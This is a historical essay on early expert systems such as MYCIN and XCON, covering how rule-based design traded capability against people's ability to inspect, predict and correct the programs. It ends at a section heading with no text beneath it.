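# Computational power and controllability in expert systems since the 1970s

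## What expert systems are, and what power and control mean for them

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice or makes decisions at specialist level in a limited field. Stanford University had two well-known ones by the mid-1970s: DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings, and MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics for bacterial infections. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982), a tutorial for designers of such programs, lists their tasks as interpreting measurements, diagnosing faults, monitoring a patient or a machine, predicting, planning and designing. In the early systems, a knowledge engineer wrote down a specialist's knowledge by hand in a form the program could use. Later builders often fitted the decision procedure to data instead, producing a learned expert system.

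Specialist knowledge matters because most of these tasks are too large for brute search. Stefik and colleagues estimate that a computer that needs 25 milliseconds to consider each candidate solution can cover about ten factorial, or 3.6 million, in a full day. They call this limit surprisingly low, and some problems in mass spectrometry involve millions of possible structures. An expert's rules of thumb let a program ignore most of the candidates.

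The power of an expert system is the range and difficulty of the tasks it performs well. Its controllability is how well people can inspect, predict and correct it. Inspecting a system means seeing why it did something. Predicting it means telling in advance what it will do, including after someone changes it. Correcting it means changing one behaviour without spoiling others. Control engineers use the word "controllability" in a different sense.

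A system can have one of these abilities and lack another. A printed tide table makes prediction easy, and a printer can correct one wrong entry without changing the rest, but the table doesn't explain why high water comes at 4.10. A program can also show every step of its reasoning on request while its builders have little idea how their next amendment will affect it. Asking whether a system is "controllable" without specifying which ability is meant therefore causes a good deal of confusion. The literature also has no settled term for these abilities as a group. Writers on early rule-based systems tended to speak of visibility, modularity and ease of modification, and later writers of maintainability, comprehensibility or interpretability.

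### The parts of a rule-based system

The classic expert system consists of production rules, which are instructions of the form "if these conditions hold, do or conclude this". The logician Emil Post proposed systems of such rules in 1943 as a general model of computation, and AI researchers adopted them to simulate human thinking and to build programs that do expert work.

The whole set of rules is the rule base. Beside it stands the working memory, a store of what the system currently holds to be true about the case at hand: that a culture came from the blood, say, or that an organism is probably *E. coli*. The inference engine is the part of the program that chooses and applies rules. It runs in a loop, which the course notes of Poplog, a programming environment, break into steps:

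1. Match: find every rule whose conditions the working memory satisfies. If there is none, halt.
2. Conflict resolution: if several rules match, pick one.
3. Act: carry out the chosen rule, which usually adds something to the working memory or removes something from it.
4. Go back to the first step.

An engine can run the same rules forward or backward, although the resulting programs behave quite differently. In forward chaining, it starts from the facts, applies any rule whose conditions they satisfy, and adds the conclusions to the facts until nothing more follows. In backward chaining, it starts from a question, such as which organism is causing an infection, and looks up the rules whose conclusions bear on it. If a condition in one of those rules is still unknown, the engine makes it the next question and repeats the process.

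In a conventional language such as ALGOL, the standard comparison in the 1970s, the programmer sets the order in which procedures run by writing the calls into the code. A pure production system has no such calls and keeps no separate record of its place in the program. On every cycle, the engine checks the whole working memory again, and in principle any rule could run next.

### Why builders expected capability and easy change together

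*An Overview of Production Systems*, by the Stanford researchers Davis and King (1975), is the most thorough early account of what follows from this design. They republished it, lightly revised, as *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, the second chapter of a 1984 book on MYCIN. They begin by setting aside computational power in the formal sense, which is equal for rules and procedures because a programmer can express anything computable in either form. The two differ in how hard a given thing is to build and in what the finished program looks like.

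Rules are easy to add because each one includes the conditions under which it applies. A knowledge engineer who finds a gap can write a rule for the missing case without editing any other rule to call it. Davis and King propose a thought experiment in which rules are removed from a production system at random. Many systems would keep behaving more or less sensibly, because whatever rule fires next still has its conditions met, whereas removing an arbitrary procedure from an ALGOL program will generally break it. They call this property modularity, and by their strict definition a program is highly modular if one can add, delete or replace any unit with no unanticipated change to the others.

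Modularity was expected to make expert systems more powerful as well as more convenient to build. Nobody could write down all of a specialist's knowledge at once, so a competent system had to grow gradually, and rules seemed well suited to this. DENDRAL's builders began with procedures, found them too inflexible, and rewrote the entire system. They then extended it to new classes of compounds by adding rules for them. Rules also made explanation simple: if each rule is a self-contained piece of knowledge, the system can explain a step by printing the rule it used. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who used production systems to model human problem solving, suspected that the mind is organised in roughly this way. Davis and King leave that question open.

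They say the approach should work well in fields such as clinical medicine, which are made up of many separate situations, each with its own appropriate response. It should work poorly in physics, where a few laws cover everything, and for any task whose steps depend closely on one another.

### Readable rules and unreadable behaviour

Rules never call one another. They interact only through the working memory, where one rule leaves a trace that another may or may not respond to. Davis and King call this an indirect, limited channel of interaction. It lets an engineer add a rule without editing the others, but they also name it as the most significant factor in making such a system's behaviour hard to analyse. Even for very simple tasks, they write, the overall behaviour may not be at all evident from a review of the rules.

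Their demonstration is the addition of two single digits, which they take, slightly simplified, from a system by Donald Waterman. As a procedure it has five lines:

```
add(m, n):
A   count := 0;  nn := n
B   L1: if count = m then return nn
C   count := successor(count)
D   nn := successor(nn)
E   go to L1
```

Anyone who has written a little code can follow this. Start from *n*, step up by one, do it *m* times, stop. Waterman's version has five production rules, which in plain words come to this:

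1. If the system is ready and the digits stand in order in memory, set the count to the first digit and wait for the two numbers, M and N.
2. If memory holds an N but no NN, create NN with the value of N.
3. If the count equals M, announce NN as the answer, write a new rule that stores this sum, and stop.
4. If memory holds a count and an NN, mark both as awaiting their successors.
5. If the list of digits begins with one digit and then another, drop the first from the list and write a new rule that makes the second its successor.

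The procedure is built around a loop, but the loop appears nowhere in this list of rules. It arises because rule 4 leaves marks that only the rules written by rule 5 can clear. In the procedure, setting *nn* to *n* is the second step and happens once. The rules have no second step, so rule 2 has to test whether this has already been done, by checking that NN has not yet been mentioned. The order of the rules also matters, although their wording doesn't show it. If rule 5 comes before rule 1, the system does not add at all.

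The comparison is a little unfair to the rules, as Davis and King concede. Waterman's system also learns. After working out 4 + 2, it has added seven new rules and can produce that sum in one step the next time. The rules build the successor function, whereas the procedure uses a ready-made one. Without these extras, the rule set would be smaller and somewhat simpler. Arithmetic is also a tightly sequenced task, for which Davis and King consider rules a poor choice, so the example is probably among the worst cases for rules. But rule 2 would still be awkward, because the program can record what it has already done only in working memory.

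Programmers who needed rules to fire in a definite sequence had one rule deposit a peculiar symbol that only one other rule would recognise. Davis and King describe this as sending a private message through a public channel. The technique works, but it amounts to a procedure call that a reader of the program has to discover. Thomas Moran, who built a production system called VIS to model how people visualise a map, reported the result of doing this in his own program: "one little slip with a tag and it goes off the track".

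A reader can learn from a rule base mostly what knowledge the system may use. It is much harder to see how the system will use it. Davis and King find that in procedures the sequence of steps is often fairly clear, but the knowledge of the field is hard to pick out from the code.

### What a strict format gives and takes away

A second feature, the narrow format for rules, has a similarly mixed effect. Most production systems allow only simple tests on one side of a rule and simple actions on the other. Because every rule has the same shape, a program can process the rules as data as well as execute them. This lets a system print the rule behind a conclusion, and it makes some automatic checking possible. A program can find two rules with the same conditions and opposite conclusions. It can also find redundant rules. For example, if D and F are enough to conclude G, a rule that requires D,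 E and F for the same conclusion adds nothing.

The drawback is that some knowledge does not fit the rule format. Repetition that takes a line or two of ordinary code may need several rules, and knowledge that is hard to express is also hard to add or change. Engineers can let a rule call ordinary code, but the explanation facility, the part of the system that answers "why?" and "how?" about its advice, cannot explain what that code does. Otherwise, they have to spread one simple idea over several rules, which keeps each rule readable but makes the whole system harder to understand. I think this is the least appreciated point in the analysis, and it means that tidying up individual rules can make a system harder to predict.

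This trade-off is easily confused with another, between what a language can express and how long a computer takes to reason with it. *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) shows that the time needed to draw correct conclusions from stored information can rise steeply as the language gets richer. Its test case is a small language for describing types of things, in which the computer must decide whether one description covers another, as "person with at least two children" covers "person with at least three male children". In the simplest version, the work grows with the square of the length of the descriptions. Adding one operator, which lets a user narrow "friend" to "male friend", makes the problem as hard as testing whether a formula of propositional logic is always true, for which computer scientists strongly doubt that any fast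 general method exists. Their earlier paper, *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (1984), called the difficulty of the computation "perilously sensitive" to small changes in the language, and Nebel (1988) extended the negative result to any non-trivial description language. According to Lowd's (2003) review of *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, Doyle and Patil objected to keeping languages small, arguing that a system's usefulness depends on more than the time its worst query takes. How fast a system answers is also separate from how easily people can understand it, and Levesque and Brachman leave open the question of what people find easy or hard to handle.

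### How a correct rule can silence another

A rule base is hardest for people to predict at conflict resolution, the step where the engine must choose among several matching rules. Davis and King list the common policies for choosing. The engine may take the rule that comes first in a fixed order, matches the most important data, is the most specific, ranks highest in a separate network of precedence, or involves the newest information. Brachman and Levesque (2005) illustrate specificity in their teaching slides with two rules. One concludes from "bird" that the animal can fly, the other concludes from "bird" and "penguin" that it cannot, and the engine prefers the rule about penguins. Real systems combine policies. According to the University of Texas' *Conflict Resolution*, OPS5, a widely used rule language, first bars a rule from firing twice on the same data, which prevents endless loops,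 and then favours rules that match the newest data.

The choice of policy has large effects. Newell built a family of production systems to simulate how people search their short-term memory, and some of them differ only in the order of two rules yet behave very differently. This is useful to a psychologist comparing theories, but it is a hazard for someone maintaining an advisory system. An invented example with four rules shows how this hazard arises.

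Suppose a small system advises the staff of a pump room. It chains forward, fires one rule per cycle, prefers the most specific rule, and never fires a rule twice on the same facts. It starts with three rules:

- Rule 1: if the pump is hot, record that it needs attention.
- Rule 2: if the pump needs attention, advise shutting it down, record the shutdown, and delete "needs attention".
- Rule 3: if a shutdown is on record, advise calling the fitter.

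An engineer then notices that the system never mentions oil, and adds another:

- Rule 4: if the pump needs attention and its oil is low, advise topping up the oil, and delete "needs attention".

Rule 4 is sound on its own. An overheating pump that is low on oil does need oil, and the deletion follows rule 2's way of marking a problem as handled. Now the system encounters a hot pump with low oil.

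| Cycle | With rules 1 to 3 | After adding rule 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 1 fires and records "needs attention" | Rule 1 fires and records "needs attention" |
| 2 | Rule 2 fires: shut the pump down | Rules 2 and 4 both match; rule 4 is more specific and fires: top up the oil |
| 3 | Rule 3 fires: call the fitter | No rule is left to fire, and the system halts |

The old system shut the pump down and called the fitter, but the new one instructs the staff to pour oil into a hot, running pump and does nothing more. Rule 2 no longer fires in this case because the system chose rule 4 over it, and rule 4 then deleted a fact that rule 2 needed. Rule 3 does not fire either, although it shares no condition with rule 4, because it depended on what rule 2 would have written.

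Inspection still works fairly well after this accident. If the staff ask why the system recommended oil, it can print rules 1 and 4, both of which are true, but the printout omits the rule that failed to fire, which is the one they need to know about. Prediction failed because the fault lies in the relation between rule 4, rule 2 and the engine's policy, so the engineer could not have found it by reading rule 4 alone. Four rules make only six pairs to compare, but a thousand make 499,500. Most of those pairs will never apply together in a real case, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will. XCON, a system for configuring computer orders, later raised this problem on an industrial scale.

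The engineer can still correct the system, but no longer by looking at one rule alone. Removing the deletion from rule 4 makes all three pieces of advice appear, but the oil still comes before the shutdown. A better repair makes rule 4 wait until a shutdown is on record, so that it fires after rule 2 and just before rule 3. To find that repair, the engineer has to know what rule 2 writes and that rule 3 will still match afterwards. One question Davis and King would ask about any system meant to grow is whether it can itself indicate that a new rule will have side effects. They had too few examples at the time to compare systems on this.

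The accident could not happen without deletion. Stefik and colleagues point out that the order in which a system applies its rules does not matter when its data and knowledge are reliable and it never has to retract anything. They add that most real tasks do not meet these conditions.

The same four rules also behave differently under another engine. If the policy is fixed order and rule 4 stands last, rule 2 fires first, the pump shuts down, and rule 4 never fires, so the engineer's correction has no effect. If the engine instead runs every matching rule in a cycle, the staff get both the advice about oil and the advice to shut down, and the fitter also comes. MYCIN worked in roughly this way. It chained backward from a question and in general applied all the rules that bore on it, because in medicine it is important to consider every possibility. Davis and King thought this kind of engine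 was the easiest to follow and extend, because an engineer could "throw the rule in the pot" and trust the system to retrieve it when it was relevant.

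## MYCIN and the control hidden in readable rules

MYCIN was a long test of the idea that a system could be built by simply adding rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a study of MYCIN's rules, reports that its first designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, wanted a simple, uniform format that was easy to modify. By 1975 the Stanford team had about 200 rules on bacteremia, the presence of bacteria in the blood. The total later reached about 500, and most of the new rules dealt with meningitis. Wyatt, of University College London, called the work the first detailed case study of a large medical rule-based system that handled uncertainty.

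MYCIN often gave its advice before the laboratory had identified the organism. It had to work out which organisms the treatment should cover and then choose drugs against them, allowing for the patient's age, allergies and response to earlier treatment. Any item of information might be missing. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, names transparency as one of the key ideas in building such a system, meaning that the system should stay understandable however complex the task.

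### One rule and three whys

Rule 543, slightly simplified, has four conditions:

1. The infection that needs treatment is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available, meaning evidence from the patient's situation and not from cultures.
3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient is receiving corticosteroids.

If all four conditions hold, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The numbers are certainty factors, which measure how strongly the evidence supports each conclusion.

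*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) follows this rule through a consultation. MYCIN has settled the first three conditions and still has to settle the fourth. Before asking about steroids directly, it chains backward through two other rules and asks the broader question of whether the patient is a compromised host, someone with weakened defences against infection. Instead of answering, the doctor types "why" three times in a row.

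1. MYCIN replies that it wants to know whether the patient is immunosuppressed, and prints rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
2. The next "why" brings up rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids.
3. The last brings up rule 543. MYCIN lists the first three conditions as already established, so the doctor can see that only the steroids are still open.

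The doctor then answers no. Rules 343 and 395 apply in turn, and the fourth condition of rule 543 is false, so rule 543 does not apply. Afterwards the doctor can ask how MYCIN concluded that the patient had not received steroids. MYCIN cites rule 395 and the question it asked just before reaching that conclusion.

When a user asks "why", MYCIN finds the rule that contains the current goal and the goal that rule would help to settle, so each further "why" moves one step up the chain of goals. When a user asks "how", it looks up the rule that produced the conclusion. The printed text comes from the same rules that the engine ran, so it is faithful to what produced the answer, which the written reasoning of a language model may not be. At first, MYCIN could not justify its choice of drugs because the team had written that part as ordinary LISP code, but Clancey fixed this by rewriting it some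 years later.

### The advice, judged blind

An early evaluation of MYCIN on bacteremia had given encouraging but unclear results, because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed among themselves about the best treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, a study by the program's builders, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) kept the judges from knowing which advice was MYCIN's. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial disease. The team ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, who could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatment the patients had actually received provided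 a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the hundred prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases accepted by most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
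|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but only two ratings out of eighty separate it from the best of the Stanford specialists, and the ratings cover only ten patients. The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, but not a much stronger one. MYCIN was also fairly sparing with drugs. Like MYCIN, the doctors who had treated the patients never missed an organism, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. In the three cases where most evaluators did not agree with MYCIN's choice, it had prescribed penicillin alone.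 In one of these, four evaluators would also have given penicillin alone, and the other four would have added a second drug.

On average, the evaluators accepted only 55.5% of the five Stanford specialists' recommendations. When specialists reject each other's advice this often, a doctor has good reason to ask what a recommendation is based on.

### What physicians said they wanted

MYCIN's builders had long expected explanation to matter. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) argued in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* that both experts and non-experts would more readily accept a program that could explain itself. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians on the question. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty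 members and affiliated local doctors, of whom 41% responded.

The physicians rated fifteen statements about what an advisory system should be able to do, on a scale from −2 to +2. They rated the ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions highest, at 1.42, followed by portability at 1.14 and an understanding of the system's own medical knowledge at 0.99. The demands that a system never err in planning treatment (−0.25) and never make an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45) ranked near the bottom. Half of the participants filled in the form again after the course. Their average rating rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of the demands stayed the same.

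Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians will reject a system that gives advice dogmatically, even if it is accurate. The questionnaire doesn't quite establish this, because respondents never had to choose between a more accurate system and one that explains itself better. They could agree that a program should explain its advice without giving anything up. The low scores for perfection probably mean that physicians tolerate the same errors in a program as in a colleague, not that they care little about accuracy. The sample was also local and partly self-selected, as Teach and Shortliffe acknowledge. MYCIN fits their conclusion awkwardly, since it gave good advice and could explain it but never went into clinical use.

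The survey also left open what would count as an explanation. MYCIN could print its rules, but Clancey was finding that students learned little from them.

### A plan in the order of the clauses

Clancey and his colleagues were building GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. They had expected to reuse the explanation facility largely unchanged. But students need to learn how to approach a case, and the rules didn't state that in a form the program could present.

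The alcoholic rule, number 535, shows the difficulty. It concludes that there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). Its five clauses look alike on the page but do three different jobs.

| Clause of rule 535 | What it is there for |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | Context: makes MYCIN settle the kind of infection first |
| Only circumstantial evidence is available | Context |
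| The meningitis is bacterial | Context: comes up only once meningitis is settled |
| The patient is older than 17 | Screening: avoids asking whether a child is an alcoholic |
| The patient is an alcoholic | The medical evidence |

The order of conditions joined by "and" matters in MYCIN, though not in logic, because the engine evaluates the clauses in turn and starts a new line of inquiry when it cannot yet decide one. Putting "meningitis" before "bacterial" therefore makes the engine work from the general diagnosis to the particular one. This is a sensible strategy, but MYCIN could not explain why it pursued one before the other, because the rule recorded them only as the first and third items in a list.

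The age limit in the fourth clause of rule 535 is a guess about who drinks, but the rule doesn't state this, and a reader could take the limit for a medical finding about which organisms infect adults. The rule also omits how alcoholism leads to meningitis. Secretions from the mouth and throat carry organisms into the lungs, and the patient's resistance is low. If an engineer deleted the age limit as medically irrelevant, MYCIN's advice for adults would stay the same, but the program would start asking about the drinking history of infants.

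Other rules existed mainly to trigger the rest. Rule 92, which Clancey calls the goal rule, has three conditions: gather information about cultures and current treatment, determine whether the organisms growing in the cultures need treatment, and consider circumstantial evidence for other organisms. Its conclusion is to determine the best therapy. Although written as an "if–then" rule, it is a procedure. Clancey had to diagram how the other rules connect to it to reconstruct the order in which MYCIN settles its main questions in every consultation. MYCIN determines whether there is an infection, then which kind, then whether any cultures are contaminated, whether any show significant growth, and what the organism is. It then determines whether a meningitis is bacterial and which bacteria to cover without evidence from a culture.

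The order of the rules, by contrast, was arbitrary. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and they were numbered in the order people had typed them in. It asked about alcohol before steroids because the alcohol rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. A student watching the questions could not tell this arbitrary order from the deliberate order of the clauses within a rule.

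### Reasons nobody wrote down

Another of MYCIN's rules advised against prescribing tetracycline to a patient under eight, because the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule base did not include this reason. A doctor who knows it can also tell when to break the rule: if a child may die of the infection and tetracycline would help, saving the child matters more than avoiding stained teeth. With only the rule, the doctor cannot tell whether the drug would discolour the child's teeth or kill the child. MYCIN's printed explanation is faithful to the rule but omits what a doctor needs to know to overrule it.

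The knowledge base left out much else, including the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Rule 543 is based on the fact that steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient vulnerable to organisms that normally live in the body, but the rule contains neither fact.

When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not reporting steps they had taken. So the experts had not left these reasons out of the rules through carelessness. Writing the rules in finer detail would not have solved the problem either, because a doctor infers many of the causal steps, such as an organism's route through the body, from the diagnosis and cannot check them before reaching it. A student needs the causal explanation to understand a rule, but working through it every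 time makes diagnosis slow.

The gaps made the system harder to correct as well as to learn from. One of MYCIN's parameters recorded whether a finding was "significant". As authors wrote new rules, the word came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. This did not make the advice worse, but the next person to edit those rules had to work out which meaning applied in each one.

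Clancey acknowledges that giving every rule the same simple shape let the team build and test MYCIN quickly at a time when few people knew how to build such systems. The program performed well without any of the missing knowledge, so its absence went unnoticed for a long time, and a blinded comparison of prescriptions could not have revealed it.

### Certainty factors and the independence of rules

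MYCIN's doctors said that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence" to it, so the program needed a way to combine partial evidence. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, describes how the team arrived at certainty factors, which run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

Suppose an adult with bacterial meningitis is on steroids and is also an alcoholic, and all the other conditions of rules 543 and 535 are certain. Rule 543 supports *E. coli* with 0.4 and rule 535 supports it with 0.2. For two positive factors *X* and *Y*, MYCIN computes

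*X* + *Y*(1 − *X*) = 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52.

Each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining distance to 1, and the order of the rules does not affect the result. When one factor is positive and the other negative, MYCIN adds them and divides by 1 minus the smaller of their absolute values. If another rule gave *E. coli* a factor of −0.3, the total would fall to 0.22 / 0.7, or about 0.31.

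Bill van Melle, a member of the project, added the division in about 1977 to correct a problem in how MYCIN combined evidence. The original version added up the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracted the second from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 then reduced it to 0.199. Since MYCIN treated anything at or below 0.2 as not known, one rule could cancel the combined effect of all the others, though no individual rule was at fault. With the division, the same evidence gives more than 0.99.

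The numbers were also hard to interpret, because most of them mixed the probability of a conclusion with the harm of overlooking it. *Pseudomonas* carries extra weight in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, but a reader sees only a number. The exact values mattered little for treatment. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to a coarser scale. With ten steps in place of the original thousand, nine cases came out exactly as before. With only two steps, so that every positive factor became 0, 0.5 or 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended drugs changed in only three. One drug often covers many organisms, so imprecise factors matter less here than they would in most fields.

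The experiment tested the size of the numbers but not whether the rules were independent enough to combine by formula, which the team had been arguing about since February 1976. Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, had given some of them factors as low as 0.05, expecting many small clues to add up. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the performance of Yu's system. Yu thought his fixed reference points made that easier, but he wrote that a newcomer's rule would probably make the program malfunction if it were added to the older rules on bacteremia.

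Clancey worked out what was wrong with an example about carrying an umbrella:

- Rule A: if the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain, expect rain (0.1).
- Rule B: if it is summer, expect rain (−0.9).
- Rule C: if there are many clouds, expect rain (0.1).

Clancey believed each rule on its own, but for a cloudy summer day with a 20% chance of rain forecast, the formula then in use gave −0.71, a firm prediction of dry weather. He would have said 0.5. Van Melle's later formula does worse, at about −0.88. Clouds and a forecast of rain are much stronger evidence of rain in summer, when they are rare, than in winter, so no single number for rule C can be right in both seasons.

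Clancey concluded that rules are independent only if, for every group of them that could succeed together, the formula gives the same number the expert would give to a single rule containing all their conditions. Ten rules about the same conclusion form 1,013 groups of two or more, and no expert will review them all. Clancey admitted that he had long assumed that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular".

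David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz generalized the argument in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (1986). If A logically implies B, and A is true, then B is true whatever else we know and however we learned A. When A only makes B more probable, both can matter. New information can change how strongly A supports B, for instance by supplying another cause for A, and two pieces of evidence from the same source should not count as independent.

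MYCIN's rules contain a case of this kind. A petechial rash, made up of tiny spots of bleeding, is evidence for the bacterium *Neisseria*. Leukemia can also cause the rash, so the rule's author added a condition that the patient does not have leukemia. This handles leukemia, but anyone who later adds another cause of such rashes to the system has to know that the *Neisseria* rule exists and edit it too. Separate rules were appealing because they were supposed to make that search unnecessary. The pump room rules interfered by deleting each other's facts, but rules about uncertain matters can interfere even when the engine applies all of them and deletes nothing.

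The builders defended MYCIN's existing model on practical grounds. In January 1976 Shortliffe wrote a memo describing five alternatives and argued that the team should seriously consider one that used the prior probability of each hypothesis. The team never implemented it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN's decisions were already excellent. Some members also preferred to ask experts for only one number per rule. Barclay Adams, at Massachusetts General Hospital, published a formal critique of the model that year, and the builders accepted that it might have failed if MYCIN had needed to name the single best diagnosis rather than a group of likely ones.

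In *Knowledge Engineering*, MYCIN's builders write that they had expected experts to add rules without looking at the rest of the rule base, and without learning how the engine used rules or combined certainty factors. Neither expectation quite held, and they gave up both. Reading a new rule was not enough to predict what it would do, so in practice they relied on testing. An engineer entered a change, ran a library of old cases overnight, and looked through a record of every case in which the advice had changed. If an old case had gone wrong, the expert and the engineer discussed it and started again. The builders regarded the slowness of this loop as a key problem in building expert systems.

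### Writing down the strategy and the reasons

Randall Davis had already given MYCIN some meta-rules, or rules about how to use other rules. One was a suggestion that, for a pelvic abscess, rules mentioning enterobacteria be used before those mentioning gram-positive rods. This moved a decision about order out of the rules' clauses and into a separate rule that people could read. The underlying principle, to consider common causes first, was still missing, and a different infection would need its own meta-rule.

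In NEOMYCIN, Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt the rule base so that the principle became an explicit rule. Its meta-rules mention no diseases. One reads, in effect, "if there are unusual causes, pursue them". It comes after the meta-rule for common causes and is marked to show that this order is deliberate. A separate taxonomy records which organisms are unusual causes of which infections. When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up its unusual causes, finds gram-negative rods, enterobacteria and *Listeria*, and pursues each in turn. Writing the strategy as separate rules lets students read it and engineers change it in one place.

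Working out what each clause was for took many hours with the people who originally wrote the rules. Clancey also warns that the approach requires experts to classify their own knowledge, and that they may need considerable help to do so. Some of the hidden order survived in a group of meta-rules for choosing questions, which stood in an arbitrary sequence because nobody had a theory of which should come first. NEOMYCIN still did not use the medical reasons behind its rules. Clancey describes a separate demonstration program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by tying each to a step in the usual course of an infection, but someone had to label the clauses by hand first.

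William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) supplied the missing reasons by recording them as it generated the program. Its test case was a program that advises on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in excess. Swartout wrote down a model of causes, such as the fact that high blood calcium disturbs the heart's rhythm in the same way as digitalis, and a set of general principles, such as reducing the dose when a patient already shows something that makes the drug's dangerous effect more likely. An automatic program writer then combined the two, breaking the overall task into smaller ones until it had working code, and kept a record of every step. When a doctor asks why the system needs the calcium level, XPLAIN can use that record to give the cause and the principle, whereas MYCIN could only have printed the rule.

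One principle could produce several checks, such as those for calcium and potassium, so correcting it would correct them all. But the builder now had to supply a causal model, the principles and a program that could turn them into code, whereas MYCIN's builders had needed only the rules. Builders had to write by hand any step that this program could not derive, and the system could not explain the reasons for those steps. Swartout's next project, Explainable Expert Systems, with Robert Neches and Johanna Moore, divided the written knowledge more finely, for example by separating the definitions of terms from the methods for solving problems. It aimed to make systems easier to maintain as well as better at explanation, so that engineers could correct the knowledge and regenerate the program. Before such a system could give advice, its builders had to state much that MYCIN's experts could leave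 implicit.

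## XCON, a rule base that became hard to change

MYCIN's builders could rerun their old cases overnight and discuss any advice that had changed, because no hospital depended on the next version. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, had less time for such checks. It began using an expert system called R1 in its factory work in January 1980 and later renamed it XCON, for "expert configurer". R1's rules described Digital's own products, so they went out of date whenever the products changed.

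### Turning an order into a computer

Digital let customers choose components from a long list, and most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. An order might omit a part that another part needed, or combine parts that would not work together. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. *R1 And Beyond* (1984), by Polit, one of Digital's AI engineers, describes this step as a bottleneck that many earlier attempts had failed to automate.

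John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took up the problem in December 1978. His *The Formative Years* (1981) explains that R1 added whatever an order lacked and worked out how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together. It kept the order and the half-finished configuration in working memory and chained forward from them. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each step. R1 needed very little search because the components can be placed in a sequence that never requires undoing an earlier placement. McDermott had expected to write rules for detecting a bad configuration and recovering from it, but he never needed them.

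One of R1's rules, PUT-UB-MODULE-6, has eight conditions. In plain words:

1. The current subtask is to put modules into the backplanes (boards with slots) of some box.
2. R1 has chosen a module to try.
3. The module is an interface for connecting terminals.
4. It has no panel space yet.
5. R1 knows how many slots it needs, and of what type.
6. A suitable backplane has that many slots free.
7. R1 knows the current load on that backplane.
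8. R1 knows where the backplane sits in the box.

If all eight conditions hold, R1 turns to the subtask of checking for panel space. The rule only affects what R1 does next and doesn't place anything. The fourth condition records whether a step has already happened, as Waterman's adding program also had to.

McDermott had promised Digital a program that would configure at least 75% of its orders correctly and that engineers could easily modify to handle the rest. In late 1979, six experts checked R1's output for 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easily fixed, 10 of them at a finer level of detail than human configurers worked at.

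R1 did worse in its first months of regular use. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes were split fairly evenly among wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, bad input, and confusion by the person reporting. Rules were therefore at fault in about two-fifths of the reports, or roughly 16% of orders. Many people at Digital had expected R1 to get 90% of orders right by then. McDermott attributed the shortfall to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

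XCON became valuable to Digital. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy, and it saved Digital an estimated $25 million a year. The page doesn't show how the savings were calculated, so the figure is only a rough indication. Digital also kept paying a growing staff to maintain XCON, which is firmer evidence of its value.

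### From 250 rules to 6,200

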